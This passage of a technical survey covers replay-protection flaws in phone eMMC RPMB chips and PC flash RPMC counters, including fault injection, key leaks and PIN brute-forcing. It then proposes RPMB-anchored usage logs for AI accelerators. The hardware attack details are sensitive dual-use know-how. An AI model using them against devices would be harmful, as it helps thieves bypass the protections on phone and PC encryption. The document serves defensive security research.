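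The attack returns the encrypted data to a state in which the right password works, so the attacker gets another round of guesses, but it does not reveal the user's password.

Fukami and colleagues also extracted keys from a Samsung chip and a SanDisk chip used in other smartphones. Both stored the key in plain text, but each model kept it in a different place, so an attacker needs an identical spare chip to locate it. The attacker also has to remove the chip with hot air and solder thin wires to it, which the researchers consider feasible for a skilled engineer.

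Three models are too few to show how common the flaw is, but they come from three manufacturers. A readable key does not comply with the JEDEC standard. The researchers also mention unnamed commercial products that let someone delete the key and clear the write counter. On such a product, an attacker could turn back the counter without the key, so even a design like Martin's, which relies on the counter alone, would fail.

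### Why the phone did not notice the extra writes

Writing 16 back into the RPMB raised the chip's write counter without the phone's involvement. Fukami and colleagues expected the TEE to detect this, but it did not, because it always adopts the value the chip reports. The researchers call this a poor implementation, but suggest one reason for it is that requiring an exact match might lock out the phone's owner after a harmless error, such as corrupted data.

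Like Qualcomm's implementation, OP-TEE takes the counter's starting value from the chip, and the protocol does not require the processor to remember it. To use the counter as evidence of tampering, the processor would have to store the last value where an attacker can't change it.

The processor cannot store such a record itself, and an attacker with the RPMB key could change it if it were stored in the RPMB's data area. The keystore is a more promising place because its HMAC depends on a secret in the processor, not on the RPMB key.

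If the keystore's HMAC covered the chip's write counter instead of the anti-rollback number, the old keystore would never become valid again on that chip after the wipe. It would be valid only at a counter value of 155, and the wipe would raise the counter to at least 156. Every write the attacker made with the stolen key would raise it further. But the TEE would have to update the keystore after every RPMB write, even writes unrelated to the keystore. It would also need a way to recover from a power cut between the RPMB write and the keystore update, as OP-TEE does by keeping two versions of its files.

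An attacker could still program the stolen key into a second chip and stop its counter at 155. The researchers did this at first because they assumed that the phone checked the counter. Fukami reports that they copied all the partitions to a chip of the same model, matched its write counter to the original's and fitted it in the phone, which did not detect the change. Fukami concludes that the attack would have failed if the phone had checked both the counter and the chip's identifier. That is probably true of a plain copy, but not of one that reports the original's identifier.

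### Making the chip accept a forged write

Fukami and Buurke tested the other assumption, that the chip refuses every write with a wrong HMAC. They used electromagnetic fault injection, in which a small coil held close to a chip emits a short pulse. The pulse can make the controller skip an instruction or corrupt a value it is using. If this happens during an HMAC check, the controller may accept a write from someone who does not have the key.

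The researchers chose three Samsung eMMC models that they had in their laboratory and whose firmware they could read. To find each chip's sensitive spots, they ran a small counting program on its controller and aimed pulses at different points on the package. If the chip replied normally but with a wrong count, the pulse had disturbed the calculation without crashing the chip.

| Samsung model | eMMC version | Pulses that disturbed the count, at the best point | Attack on the RPMB |
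|---|---|---|---|
| KLMAG2GE4A | 4.41 | About 30% | Succeeded |
| KLM8G1WEMB | 5.0 | Under 10% | Succeeded |
| KLMBG2JETD | 5.1 | Some, rate not stated | Not tried, because the chip stopped responding during these tests |

The attack worked on both models the researchers could try it on. The third model, which follows the newest of the three eMMC versions, may or may not resist it.

They programmed a key into each chip, then sent write requests with a deliberately wrong HMAC and fired a pulse during each one. Usually the chip returned an authentication failure or another error, or crashed. When a pulse arrived at the right moment, the chip returned a success code, stored the data and raised its write counter by one.

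A processor could not detect this by following the rules for doubtful writes. If it read the record back with a fresh nonce, the chip would return the forged data with a valid HMAC, because the chip now stores that data as genuine. Unlike in the attack that Western Digital disclosed, the attacker does not have to wait for the processor to sign a useful write, and can choose any data.

Once the researchers knew the right moment, they repeated the experiment on new chips, and both models accepted a forged write in fewer than ten attempts. Fukami puts the success rate at about 30% for the first model and 10% for the other. The researchers compared the user data before and after the attack and found no changes, and within the RPMB only the targeted block was different.

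Another hundred attempts on each model caused several errors in the user data, though apparently none in the RPMB. The researchers could repair these errors by rewriting the affected sectors. The earlier search for sensitive points was more destructive, so they recommend doing it on a spare chip and backing up the target chip first. An attacker with only one chip and no backup risks losing the data they want.

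The equipment cost less than $7,000. The paper concludes that most attackers could afford this, while Fukami's thesis says it is within reach of "well-resourced attackers". The thesis seems more accurate, because the attacker also needs spare chips and detailed knowledge of the eMMC protocol.

A pulse does not give the attacker the key, so each forged write needs another successful pulse. In most cases, the attack can only raise the write counter, and a design that uses the counter as its version number would detect the change. KLMAG2GE4A was an exception. It keeps the counter in its controller's working memory, and several pulses changed it to an unexpected value. The researchers then had to restore the proper value.

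The researchers explain what a forged write could do to a finished product, though they did not attack one. NXP, whose processors most large carmakers use, recommends storing the bootloader's lock state and the public key that verifies Android in the RPMB. An attacker could change the lock state to start modified software, or replace the public key and sign a modified system that the device would accept as genuine.

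### Undocumented commands in the controller

Fukami and Buurke could correct the write counter because Samsung's controllers accept commands that are not in the eMMC standard. The security researcher Oran Avraham found these commands while investigating Galaxy S3 phones that suddenly stopped working because of a bug in their storage chips' firmware. In a talk summary published by the CCC, a German association of hackers, Avraham describes using the commands to copy the controller's memory and eventually run code on it. This made it possible to repair a dead phone with software alone.

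In the pulse study, the commands let the researchers read the firmware, run their counting program and repair corrupted data. The commands were useful but not essential. Pulses also change the error codes that a chip returns for an RPMB write, so an attacker could use those codes to find the sensitive points.

The commands may be a more serious weakness than the pulses. All three controllers had their memory protection unit switched off, so anyone who could write to the controller's memory could also replace code there. Fukami and Buurke conclude that this by itself breaks the security of the RPMB on KLMAG2GE4A and KLM8G1WEMB, because an attacker can alter the firmware. They had not fully analysed the third model's firmware.

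Such an attack would need no pulse and perhaps no physical access. Avraham used the commands on a storage chip inside a phone, so malware that controls Linux might be able to send them too. Neither study demonstrates this, and a phone's storage driver could block them. The RPMB is supposed to be safe even if an attacker controls the whole normal world, but a command that can rewrite the controller's code would remove that protection. The researchers found the same commands in an eMMC chip that was still in mass production at the time of their study.

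Samsung could fix this in new chips by disabling the commands before sale or by having the controller accept them only with a valid signature.

### Defences inside the chip

Fukami and colleagues argue that manufacturers should store the authentication key in fuses inside the controller. They think other measures would add little security as long as an attacker can read the key from the flash. An attacker would then have to open the controller and read the fuses, run code on the controller, or deduce the key from the controller's power use or radio emissions while it computes an HMAC. Earlier researchers have deduced an HMAC key this way, though only in a simulation.

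Storing a 32-byte key takes 256 fuses. Only the circuit that computes the HMAC should be able to read them, because otherwise an attacker could use undocumented commands to run code that reads the key. Fuses do not protect against pulse attacks, which never use the key.

Fukami and Buurke recommend defending against pulses by checking the HMAC more than once, with a random delay between checks. With two checks, the attacker needs two successful pulses for one write and cannot know when to send the second. If each pulse works 30% of the time and the checks are independent, both pulses work 9% of the time, and the average number of attempts rises from about 3 to 11. If each pulse works 10% of the time, the average rises from 10 to 100.

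The random delay could raise these averages to about 560 and 5,000 attempts, if the second check can begin at any of fifty moments and one pulse can affect only one of them. Both are well above the hundred attempts after which the researchers found damaged user data. An attacker with a full backup could keep restoring the data, but each pulse also risks destroying the chip.

The controller should also be stricter about the result of the check. In the two models that the pulses defeated, the checking routine returns zero for a wrong HMAC, and the controller treats any other value as approval. A pulse that skips the routine is enough to pass the check, because the location from which the controller reads the result already holds a nonzero value. Fukami and Buurke suggest accepting only one specific 32-bit number, which a randomly corrupted value would match about once in four billion attempts.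 An attacker might still skip the instruction that tests for this number, so the controller needs the repeated checks as well.

Their last software defence is a constant-time comparison. The Samsung routine compares the HMAC four bytes at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker who could measure exactly when it stopped could work out the HMAC for one forged write in eight parts, each with about four billion possible values. The correct HMAC would stay the same between guesses, because refused writes do not change the counter. At a hundred guesses per second, this would take more than five years on average. A constant-time comparison costs the manufacturer little and rules out this attack, but it would not have stopped the attack with pulses.

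The paper also mentions circuits that detect or dampen sudden voltage changes. The examples it cites concern attacks on the power supply, and one has only been simulated, so it is unclear how well such circuits would work against electromagnetic pulses. Fukami and Buurke did not build or test any of the defences they propose.

Better tools may reduce the work and expertise needed to find the right settings for an attack. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes software that searches for them automatically. Both of its search strategies made a test device accept a wrong password in every trial, while two other search methods failed to do so with the same search budget. The test devices were not storage chips, and a random delay would still make each attempt depend on luck.

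### Manufacturers' responses and newer storage

Samsung investigated the pulse attack, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2024-31955. NVD's *CVE-2024-31955 Detail* (2024) names the two models that accepted forged writes. It lists no fix and links only to Samsung's general security updates page. GCVE's *CVE-2024-31955* (2024) rates the severity at 4.9 out of 10, because the attack is complex and requires physical access. On 16 October 2024, the day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The rating covers only the pulse attack, and the undocumented commands might deserve a higher rating if malware can use them.

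Fukami and colleagues reported the plain-text key storage to Silent Circle, maker of the Blackphone, in June 2023 and to SK Hynix a month later. Their paper does not mention a reply from either company. Chips already in use will probably keep this weakness, because a software update cannot move the key into fuses that a chip lacks.

Both studies cover only eMMC chips, and the storage in the Blackphone dates from about 2015. UFS and NVMe devices also have controllers that must store a key and check HMACs, so they could have the same faults, but manufacturers may have learned from the older designs. Fukami and Buurke left this question to future research. No physical attack on the RPMB of a UFS or NVMe device seems to have been published as of late 2026.

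The closest recent work uses the storage chip to attack the processor. In *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets*, a Black Hat Asia talk, Fu, Chen and Qin (2026) watched the signals between a processor and its eMMC chip to learn when the processor was verifying its start-up software. According to the abstract, this let them time their glitches precisely enough to bypass secure boot on real embedded devices. An attacker who can do that may not need to break the storage chip, because modified software on the processor could use the TEE's own code to sign RPMB writes, or ignore what the RPMB contains.

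Since the Galaxy S21, Samsung's premium phones have also had an embedded secure element, a separate chip for encryption. *Forensic recovery via chip transplantation in samsung smartphones* (2025) found that investigators who move the processor and flash from a damaged phone to a working board must move the secure element too, even if the user never set a password. If that chip also keeps the count of failed passwords, rewriting the RPMB would not give an attacker more guesses.

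## Serial-flash counters in PCs, a deployed test of the same design

Many recent PCs depend on storage outside the processor, much as phones do. Their processors usually contain a firmware TPM, which limits PIN guesses and protects disk encryption keys but has no permanent memory of its own. The processor encrypts the firmware TPM's state, including its count of failed guesses, and stores it on the serial flash chip that holds the PC's start-up firmware. To detect an old copy of this state, some PCs use a replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC) inside the same flash chip. The processor can reach that counter only over wires on the mainboard, where an attacker can attach a device.

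Werling and colleagues tested the flash chips, how processors use them, and finished PCs, so their study shows how well the whole system works in products on sale.

### A counter without a data area

RPMC began with the *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification (EAS)*, which Intel released in March 2013. JEDEC copied it in 2021 as the standard JESD260. Intel designed RPMC to detect attacks by someone who can remove and reprogram the flash chip, record its signals and replay them, or insert hardware that alters them on the way. Intel's example is a PC that stores a licence for a cloud service and whose user may have a reason to cheat. The patent *Secure replay protected storage*, which covers similar counters, also lists replacing the chip among "user attacks".

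Each chip has at least four 32-bit counters, and each counter has its own root key. The manufacturer writes the root key once, when the processor and the flash chip are first powered up together. After every later power-up, the processor sends the chip four bytes called key data, and both sides compute a temporary key:

- session key = HMAC(root key, key data)

The session key authenticates all later commands until the power goes off. As with an RPMB, a request to raise a counter contains the counter's current value and an HMAC. Also as with an RPMB, the reply to a read is authenticated and repeats the nonce from the request, which RPMC calls a tag.

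| | RPMB | RPMC |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Data and a write counter | Counters only |
| Keys | One permanent key | A permanent root key and a session key for each start |
| Nonce | 16 bytes | 12 bytes |
| Confirmation of a change | Reply with the new counter value and an HMAC | Status byte with no HMAC |
| At the maximum value | Refuses further writes | Not specified |

The status byte has no HMAC, so the processor can confirm an increment only by reading the counter afterwards. Intel kept the same commands in a newer version for eSPI, another bus on PC mainboards, and revised its *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2022) in June 2025.

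### Microsoft's requirements

Microsoft's hardware rules for Windows treat RPMB and RPMC as alternatives. Werling and colleagues found that the first two versions of the Windows 10 rules required neither. Version 1703 made RPMC mandatory, from 2019 for firmware TPMs on consumer PCs. In March 2019, shortly before that deadline, Microsoft replaced the requirement with a more general rule that PCs should encrypt and authenticate any TPM state kept in external memory and protect it from rollback. Microsoft names RPMB and RPMC as examples of suitable storage, and lists the variables that limit PIN guessing as part of the state. The rule took effect on 1 October 2020, but only for platforms with the necessary hardware.

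The Windows 11 rules also leave the method of rollback protection open. They require it on Intel platforms with TPM firmware version 600 or later, on AMD platforms from the Zen 2 4000 series onwards, and on Qualcomm platforms "with RPMB-capable storage". Read literally, the Qualcomm condition lets a manufacturer avoid the requirement by choosing storage without an RPMB.

### Nine computers and an old flash image

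In their simplest test, Werling and colleagues copied the contents of a PC's flash chip, started the PC and changed the firmware TPM's state, for example by entering a wrong PIN. They then shut the PC down and wrote the copy back to the chip.

| Computer | Processor | RPMC in flash? | Old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel NUC (2015) | Intel Core i3-6100U | No | Detected |
| ASUS desktop (2019) | AMD Ryzen 5 3600 | No | Accepted |
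| Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro (2021) | AMD Ryzen 5600H | Yes | Detected |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T15 (2021) | Intel Core i7-1165G7 | Yes | Detected |
| MSI desktop (2024) | Intel Core i5-14400 | No | Detected |
| MSI desktop (2024) | AMD Ryzen 5 9600X | No | Accepted |
| Framework Laptop 13 (2024) | Intel Core Ultra 5 125H | Yes | Detected |
| HP OmniBook 3 (2025) | AMD Ryzen AI 5 330 | Yes | Detected |
| Acer Aspire 14 AI (2025) | Intel Core Ultra 5 226V | No | Detected |

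The three Intel PCs without an RPMC must have another form of protection, probably the timer-based counter that Dmitry Sklyarov described in a 2017 analysis of Intel's security engine. AMD's processors appear to have no such fallback. Two AMD desktops are a small sample, but they date from 2019 and 2024, so the gap is unlikely to be a fault in one generation. The 2024 machine doesn't seem to meet Microsoft's Windows 11 rule. The rule may not apply to the 2019 machine, because its processor predates the 4000 series.

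The seven PCs that detected the old state reset the firmware TPM to an empty state. Windows then asked for its BitLocker disk-encryption recovery key, and the user had to set up a new PIN. Someone who can rewrite the flash chip can therefore still destroy the TPM's secrets, but gains no extra guesses at the PIN.

### AMD does not check that the counter moved

The OmniBook detected the old state because its RPMC had gone up in the meantime. To keep the counter still, the researchers removed the flash chip and put a small circuit board between it and the processor. Suppose that the saved state has the number 41 and the counter is also at 41:

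1. The attacker enters wrong PINs. The processor stores a new state with the number 42 and sends the command to raise the counter.
2. The board blocks the command and returns a status byte that reports success.
3. The laptop restarts, and the board writes the state with the number 41 back to the flash chip.
4. The processor reads the counter with a fresh tag. The chip returns 41 with a valid HMAC, so the processor accepts the old state.

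The attacker needs no key, because only the status byte is forged. The attack exploits AMD's firmware, which does not read the counter after raising it, and requires no fault in the flash chip. Intel's firmware reads the counter after every increment. AMD can fix this with an update, provided the update also prevents anyone from reinstalling the older firmware.

Some AMD processors contain Pluton, a Microsoft-designed security core that can run Microsoft's own firmware TPM. Werling and colleagues saw the same unverified increments when Pluton was in use, so they expect the attack to work there too.

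### Winbond's chips leak the session key

Intel's extra read would reveal a blocked increment. The researchers defeated this check on the Framework laptop by obtaining the key that authenticates the counter. They briefly lowered the supply voltage of the laptop's Winbond flash chip, and the chip returned its session key in reply to an ordinary status request. They think the chip uses the same register for HMAC results and status replies, and that the voltage drop stops it from clearing the register in between. Both Winbond product lines they tested had the fault, and only a new chip design can remove it at its source.

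Intel's firmware sends the same key data at every start, so the session key stays the same. A single leak of that key let the researchers' board sign any counter value they chose at every later start. New key data would produce a new key at each restart, leaving the leaked one of little use.

Random key data would force an attacker to repeat the voltage drop each time. This might not be much of an obstacle, since extraction takes about a second and the board can report that the chip is busy until extraction succeeds. It would still have complicated this attack, because the board that was fast enough for the Framework laptop had no circuit for lowering the voltage.

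### From a rollback to a PIN

Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Windows, allows PINs as short as four digits because the TPM limits guessing. According to Microsoft's documentation, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every 10 minutes. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 69 days.

On the OmniBook, the researchers' board restored the old TPM state at every restart. Windows itself allows only five guesses per start, so a script repeatedly typed five PINs and restarted the laptop. At an average of 4.14 guesses a minute, it could try all four-digit PINs in 40 hours. BitLocker's start-up prompt has no limit beyond the TPM's, so the Framework laptop allowed 32 guesses per start. At 34.1 guesses a minute, the maximum time to guess a six-digit BitLocker PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days.

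These worst cases are extrapolated from short runs. In both demonstrations, the researchers set the PIN themselves and started close enough to reach it on the 236th guess. This took 57 minutes on the OmniBook, excluding time lost to a stuck script, and just under 7 minutes on the Framework laptop. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), the researchers also changed firmware settings to slow the link to the flash chip, because their board could not keep up. A password on those settings might hinder a thief using the same board.

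The 69-day figure probably understates the normal protection. On the OmniBook, the TPM's recovery time rose from 10 minutes to two hours after Windows set up the PIN, and two other laptops also used two hours. With that delay, finding a four-digit PIN without the attack could take 833 days.

Each extra PIN digit multiplies the worst-case guessing time by ten. A six-digit PIN raises it from 40 hours to 168 days for Windows Hello, and an eight-digit PIN raises it from 20 days to about six years for BitLocker.

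### Counters that overflow or return wrong values

Werling and colleagues tested five RPMC flash chips in isolation, two each from Winbond and Macronix and one from GigaDevice. On all five, incrementing the counter at its maximum value returned it to zero. Neither Intel's specification nor JEDEC's standard defines what should happen in this case.

Macronix confirmed the overflow but dismissed it as impractical, because reaching the maximum would take about 680 years. That figure matches the shortest update interval that a chip can declare under Intel's specification, which is five seconds:

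- 2^32 increments × 5 seconds ≈ 680 years

However, the researchers' chips accepted increments much more often than the recommended interval allows. The Winbond counter overflowed after about four weeks and the other makers' counters after about six, a rate of more than a thousand increments a second. A calculation based on the recommended interval is therefore a poor estimate of how long an attacker who ignores it would need to overflow the counter.

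The attacker still needs a valid HMAC for each increment. Getting the processor to supply them would be slow, and Intel limits a trusted application to 100 increments or resets in one period, to avoid wearing out the flash. An attacker with a leaked Winbond key could sign the increments directly, but forging replies is much quicker. For a firmware TPM, an overflow allows only one reuse of an old state before the attacker has to overflow the counter again. An overflow would matter more if a manufacturer used the counter to enforce a minimum firmware version, because every older version could become valid again. Werling and colleagues found no product that does this.

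The GigaDevice chip had another fault. In about 10% of attempts, a drop in voltage during a counter read made the chip return a value lower than the true count, with the right tag and a valid HMAC. The wrong values varied, so an attacker could not easily get the value that matched a saved state, and the researchers considered the practical risk low.

### How the companies responded

Their paper records the responses up to mid-November 2026. TU Berlin's press release of 26 November, *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), adds later responses from AMD and Intel.

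| Organisation | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Unverified increments | Confirmed the flaw; plans updates from November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Winbond | Leaked session key | Is considering a new chip design, but has given no date |
| Intel | Repeated key data | Calls it a weakness, not a vulnerability, and blames the other company's flash chip |
| Microsoft | Guessing of Windows Hello PINs | Rated it "moderate" and now recommends at least six digits |
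| JEDEC | Unspecified overflow | Said it would forward the proposal to its committee |
| Macronix | Overflow | Closed the report |
| GigaDevice | Wrong counter values | Asked for details so that it could reproduce the fault |

AMD had known about the unverified increments since February 2026. It confirmed them on 17 November, according to The Hacker News, and its updates will cover most of the affected processors. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026) that the flaw is CVE-2026-43613, with a severity of 5.1 out of 10.

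Reading the counter after each increment will stop the attack on the OmniBook. It will not protect an AMD laptop whose Winbond chip leaks the key, because an attacker can then forge the reply. It also will not protect desktops without RPMC, a problem the researchers reported to AMD only in November. Microsoft's advice does not fully solve the problem either, because BitLocker PINs already default to six digits, and an attacker can try every six-digit PIN in at most 20 days.

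Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel return to its timer-based counter on PCs with Winbond flash. This would move the counter off the exposed wires, but they tested the timer-based protection only against a plain rollback. Intel warns developers that removing the PC's coin battery erases trusted applications' counters unless they are replay-protected and stored in serial flash. If removing the battery also erases the timer-based counter, the firmware would need a safe way to start without a valid count.

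### Which findings apply to RPMBs

AMD's mistake is easier to avoid with an RPMB, because the RPMB's reply to a write has an HMAC. Software loses this advantage if it relies on an unauthenticated signal, such as an NVMe drive's report that a command completed. The attack would then be even simpler than on the OmniBook, because blocking a write leaves the old record in place and the attacker has nothing to restore. Software that checks the reply still has to read the data back when it can't tell whether a write succeeded.

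The Winbond fault comes from the design of the company's own RPMC circuits, and nobody has shown the same fault in an RPMB. But RPMB keys can also be at risk of leaking, since some eMMC chips stored them in plain text. A key leak from an RPMB would also be worse than one from an RPMC, because an RPMB has no session keys and its only key is permanent.

For the same reason, an RPMB has no equivalent of Intel's repeated key data. Repeating the key data makes recorded replies easier to reuse, because only the 12-byte tag then changes between reads. An attacker would need about 2^48 recorded replies and 2^48 attempts to get one accepted, compared with 2^64 of each if the key data were random. An RPMB always uses the same key, but an attacker would still need about 2^64 of each, because the RPMB's 16-byte nonce is as long as Intel's tag and key data combined.

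An RPMB's counter can't overflow because it stops at its maximum. The wrong values from GigaDevice's chips might also occur in an RPMB, because a disturbed chip can sign a wrong number with a valid HMAC. Fukami and Buurke also used pulses to change the write counter in a Samsung eMMC chip.

Any processor that keeps its state on outside storage and has no counter to check that state against can fail in the same way as the two AMD desktops. This could include a processor in a server whose drives lack an RPMB.

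Physical interception may be harder with newer storage because UFS and NVMe links are much faster than serial flash. The Berlin researchers' board used a microcontroller that costs about five dollars, and it already had trouble keeping up with serial flash. But where the normal world relays the frames, as with OP-TEE, malware can block a write without any extra hardware.

Serial-flash counters have the same repair problem as replay-protected memory blocks. During the study, a wrong supply voltage destroyed the Framework laptop's flash chip, and the processor would not accept another chip's root key. Framework told the researchers that its repair process for that board allows only a full replacement.

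Werling and colleagues tested only PCs with Intel and AMD processors, so their results do not show how well Qualcomm laptops resist the same attacks. Microsoft's rule for Qualcomm laptops refers to RPMB-capable storage.

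## Could an external block keep an accelerator's usage log fresh?

Governments may want to check how much computing a company or another country has used to train AI models, and one way is for every accelerator to keep a log of its own use. An owner who had broken a limit could then try to restore a copy of the log from before the forbidden training run. The attacker would therefore be the accelerator's owner, whereas a replay-protected counter in a phone or PC defends the owner against a thief.

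### Proposals that need a protected counter

In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested that the accelerator keep a hash of its log in permanent memory on the chip, or sign the hash and send it to a trusted server that has to acknowledge it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that accelerators issue a signed certificate for each workload. To stop owners from hiding certificates, each chip would also store a count of them in fuses or other on-chip memory that can only count upwards. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want counters that keep their value without power, and name flash memory as a likely candidate.

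None of these proposals appears to specify an RPMB, and they leave open where the rewritable memory would go. As Martin explained for phone processors, modern logic-chip manufacturing processes cannot include it. Accelerators use the most advanced of these processes, which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) puts below 7 nanometres. Fuses are possible, but Petrie guessed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that an existing accelerator might have only tens or hundreds of unused ones. A log with one entry a minute would need 2.6 million fuses over five years. An outside chip with an RPMB is therefore worth considering.

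An RPMB would supply only part of the system, because the accelerator also needs a trustworthy meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as still requiring research, and cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. Today's accelerators count their operations, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset those counters. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

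### A log with its anchor in an RPMB

Suppose an accelerator has a small security processor on its die. This processor runs only verified firmware, measures use in minutes and can stop the computing cores. It derives two keys from a secret in its fuses. One is the RPMB authentication key, which it shares with the storage chip, and the other is a log key, which never leaves the die.

The log sits in ordinary storage, such as a file on the server's drive. Its records form a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

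- hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1) followed by record n)

Changing or removing any record changes every later hash, so anyone who knows the latest hash can check the whole log. The RPMB holds the anchor, as in OP-TEE. The anchor consists of the latest record's number, its hash, the total minutes charged so far, and an HMAC over all three made with the log key. These fields take 4, 32, 8 and 32 bytes, so the 76-byte anchor fits in a single 256-byte block, which an eMMC chip either writes completely or leaves unchanged.

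Each record causes exactly one accepted write to this RPMB, and nothing else writes to it, so the record number always equals the chip's write counter. This protects against someone who has extracted the RPMB key or can make the chip accept a forged write. Such an attacker can put an old anchor back, but doing so raises the write counter, which then doesn't match the number in the old anchor. The attacker would need the log key to correct that number.

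Suppose the write counter is at 41, and the anchor contains the number 41 and a total of 600 minutes. When the power comes on, the security processor takes these steps:

1. It reads the write counter and then the anchor, each with a fresh nonce.
2. It checks the anchor's HMAC and confirms that the anchor's number is 41.
3. It reads the end of the log from ordinary storage and confirms that record 41 produces the hash in the anchor.
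4. It adds record 42, which notes the restart and charges minute 601, and updates the anchor. It then reads the anchor back, because an attacker may still hold a frame signed before the restart.
5. It lets the computing cores start.

If step 2 fails, the processor keeps the cores off. If only step 3 fails, the log is missing or out of date, but the processor still has the correct total. It can note the loss in a new record and continue. An owner who deletes the log therefore hides what the accelerator did, but not how long it worked.

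Shortly before minute 601 ends, the processor writes record 43, which describes the work done and adds the next minute to the total. It waits until the record is safely in ordinary storage, then updates the anchor to number 43 and 602 minutes. If power fails between the two steps, the log contains one record that the anchor does not cover, and the processor discards that record at the next start. *CRISP* handles this case less well, because a crash between saving the state and raising the counter leaves the program unable to restart without a fresh environment.

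To query the log, an inspector sends a random nonce. The security processor reads the counter and the anchor again, then signs the anchor, the nonce and its firmware version with the accelerator's private key. Baker and colleagues propose a signed reply of this kind. The inspector checks the signature, asks the owner for the log and recomputes the chain. If the last hash equals the signed one, the log is complete and current. Only a holder of the RPMB key can check the storage chip's replies, so the inspector has to trust the accelerator's firmware to check and report them correctly.

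Inspectors could miss a rollback even if they remembered the total from their previous visit. Suppose an accelerator without any counter reports 600 minutes at one visit. The owner runs it for another 400, restores the log from the day of the visit and runs it for 10 more. At the next visit it reports 610. Because the total has gone up, the inspectors would not notice that 400 minutes are missing.

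### How often to write

CRISP lists 19.97 milliseconds for a write to an eMMC chip's RPMB and 3.8 milliseconds for a read, with a small security computer called the USB Armory as its model. At that speed the chip can accept about 50 writes a second. The 32-bit write counter would then run out in about 2.7 years:

- 2^32 writes ÷ 50 writes per second ≈ 86 million seconds

O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators stay in use for around three years, so a log written at full speed could exhaust its counter before the accelerator is retired. At slower rates, the counter's limit hardly matters.

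| Anchor updates | Writes in five years | Time until the counter runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a second | 7.9 billion, more than the counter allows | 2.7 years |
| 10 a second | 1.6 billion | 13.6 years |
| 1 a second | 158 million | 136 years |
| 1 a minute | 2.6 million | About 8,200 years |
| 1 an hour | 44,000 | About 490,000 years |

CRISP's optimized version allows at most ten counter updates a second, partly to make the hardware last longer. An accelerator can update the counter much less often, because an inspector looking for a training run of several weeks does not need to know what happened in each second.

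Flash cells may wear out before the counter reaches its maximum, a risk O'Gara and colleagues warn of for any counter kept in flash. Rewriting one small anchor 2.6 million times works only if the storage chip's controller spreads the writes over many cells, so a designer would need an endurance figure from the chip's maker. The alternatives on sale look worse, though. CRISP gives a limit of 300,000 to 1.4 million increments for the counters in TPMs, so at one increment a minute they would last between seven months and 2.7 years.

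The delay is negligible. A write and two reads take about 28 milliseconds, or 0.05% of a minute, and the computing cores can keep working meanwhile. Storage is not a problem either, as long as the log stays outside the RPMB. At one 256-byte record a minute, the log grows by about 135 MB a year and would fill the largest eMMC RPMB, at 16 MB, in 45 days.

### What a power cut can hide

A simpler log would record use only after it has happened. It would lose any use since the last update whenever the power failed, and an owner can cut the power on purpose. Suppose the accelerator updates its anchor once an hour and takes five minutes to restart. An owner who cuts the power 59 minutes after each restart gets 59 minutes of unlogged work out of every 64, or 92% of the time. With updates every minute, the owner could still get 59 seconds of unlogged work in every six minutes, or 16% of the time.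 Training programs save their progress regularly, so the restarts need not lose much work.

Recording usage in advance removes the incentive. In the design above, the cores may work during minute 601 only after the anchor includes it. If the owner cuts the power ten seconds into that minute, the log overstates use by 50 seconds. An honest operator whose accelerator restarts ten times in a month loses at most ten minutes of the month's 43,200, or 0.02%. If the accelerator recorded usage an hour at a time, the loss could reach ten hours, or 1.4%.

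O'Gara and colleagues describe other remedies, including having the chip round its counter up at each start by the most usage that might have gone unrecorded. This is equivalent to counting usage in advance, provided the chip stops working whenever an update fails. Otherwise, an owner could block updates and run the chip for a month, and the rounding would add only one interval's usage.

They also suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the current value when power fails. With an RPMB, the capacitor would have to run the security processor and the storage chip for at least the 20 milliseconds that a write takes. An owner could defeat it by cutting the data wires instead of the power.

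A third possibility comes from CRISP, whose programs can wait for the counter before they release a result. An accelerator could likewise hold back its results until the log covers them. But accelerators that train a model together exchange results constantly, and waiting is expensive. When a disk-heavy test program waited after only 1% of its writes, its speed fell to 31% of what it had been without waiting. (CRISP simulated the RPMB in these tests, using the latencies above.)

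### Three places for the block

The block could sit on the accelerator's circuit board, in one of the server's NVMe drives, or in the eMMC chip of a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control a server remotely.

| Place | What carries the messages | If the owner moves the accelerator | Accelerators per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated chip on the accelerator board | Short wires on the board | The block moves with it | One |
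| Server's NVMe drive | The server's operating system | The block stays behind | Up to seven, with separate targets |
| Management controller's eMMC | The controller's firmware | The block stays behind | All those in the server |

A dedicated chip is the most secure of the three. It can share a sealed enclosure with the accelerator, so the owner would have to open the enclosure to reach the wires. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting ordinary flash in such an enclosure and filtering its power supply against glitches. A dedicated chip also makes it simple to match record numbers to the write counter, because no other program uses the block. However, the accelerator needs an interface to the chip, and existing designs may not have one.

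A separate security chip could provide that interface. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that checks how an accelerator is used. This processor could be a separate chip or part of a larger one. A separate chip made with an older manufacturing process could include its own rewritable memory, as TPMs do. It would then not need an RPMB, but its link to the accelerator would need protection.

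Using an RPMB on the server's own drive would cost nothing extra, but many data-centre drives may lack one. Every message would also pass through the owner's operating system. Administrators routinely replace drives, and each replacement would look like an attack. A server with eight accelerators would need eight RPMB targets, but NVMe allows only seven per drive.

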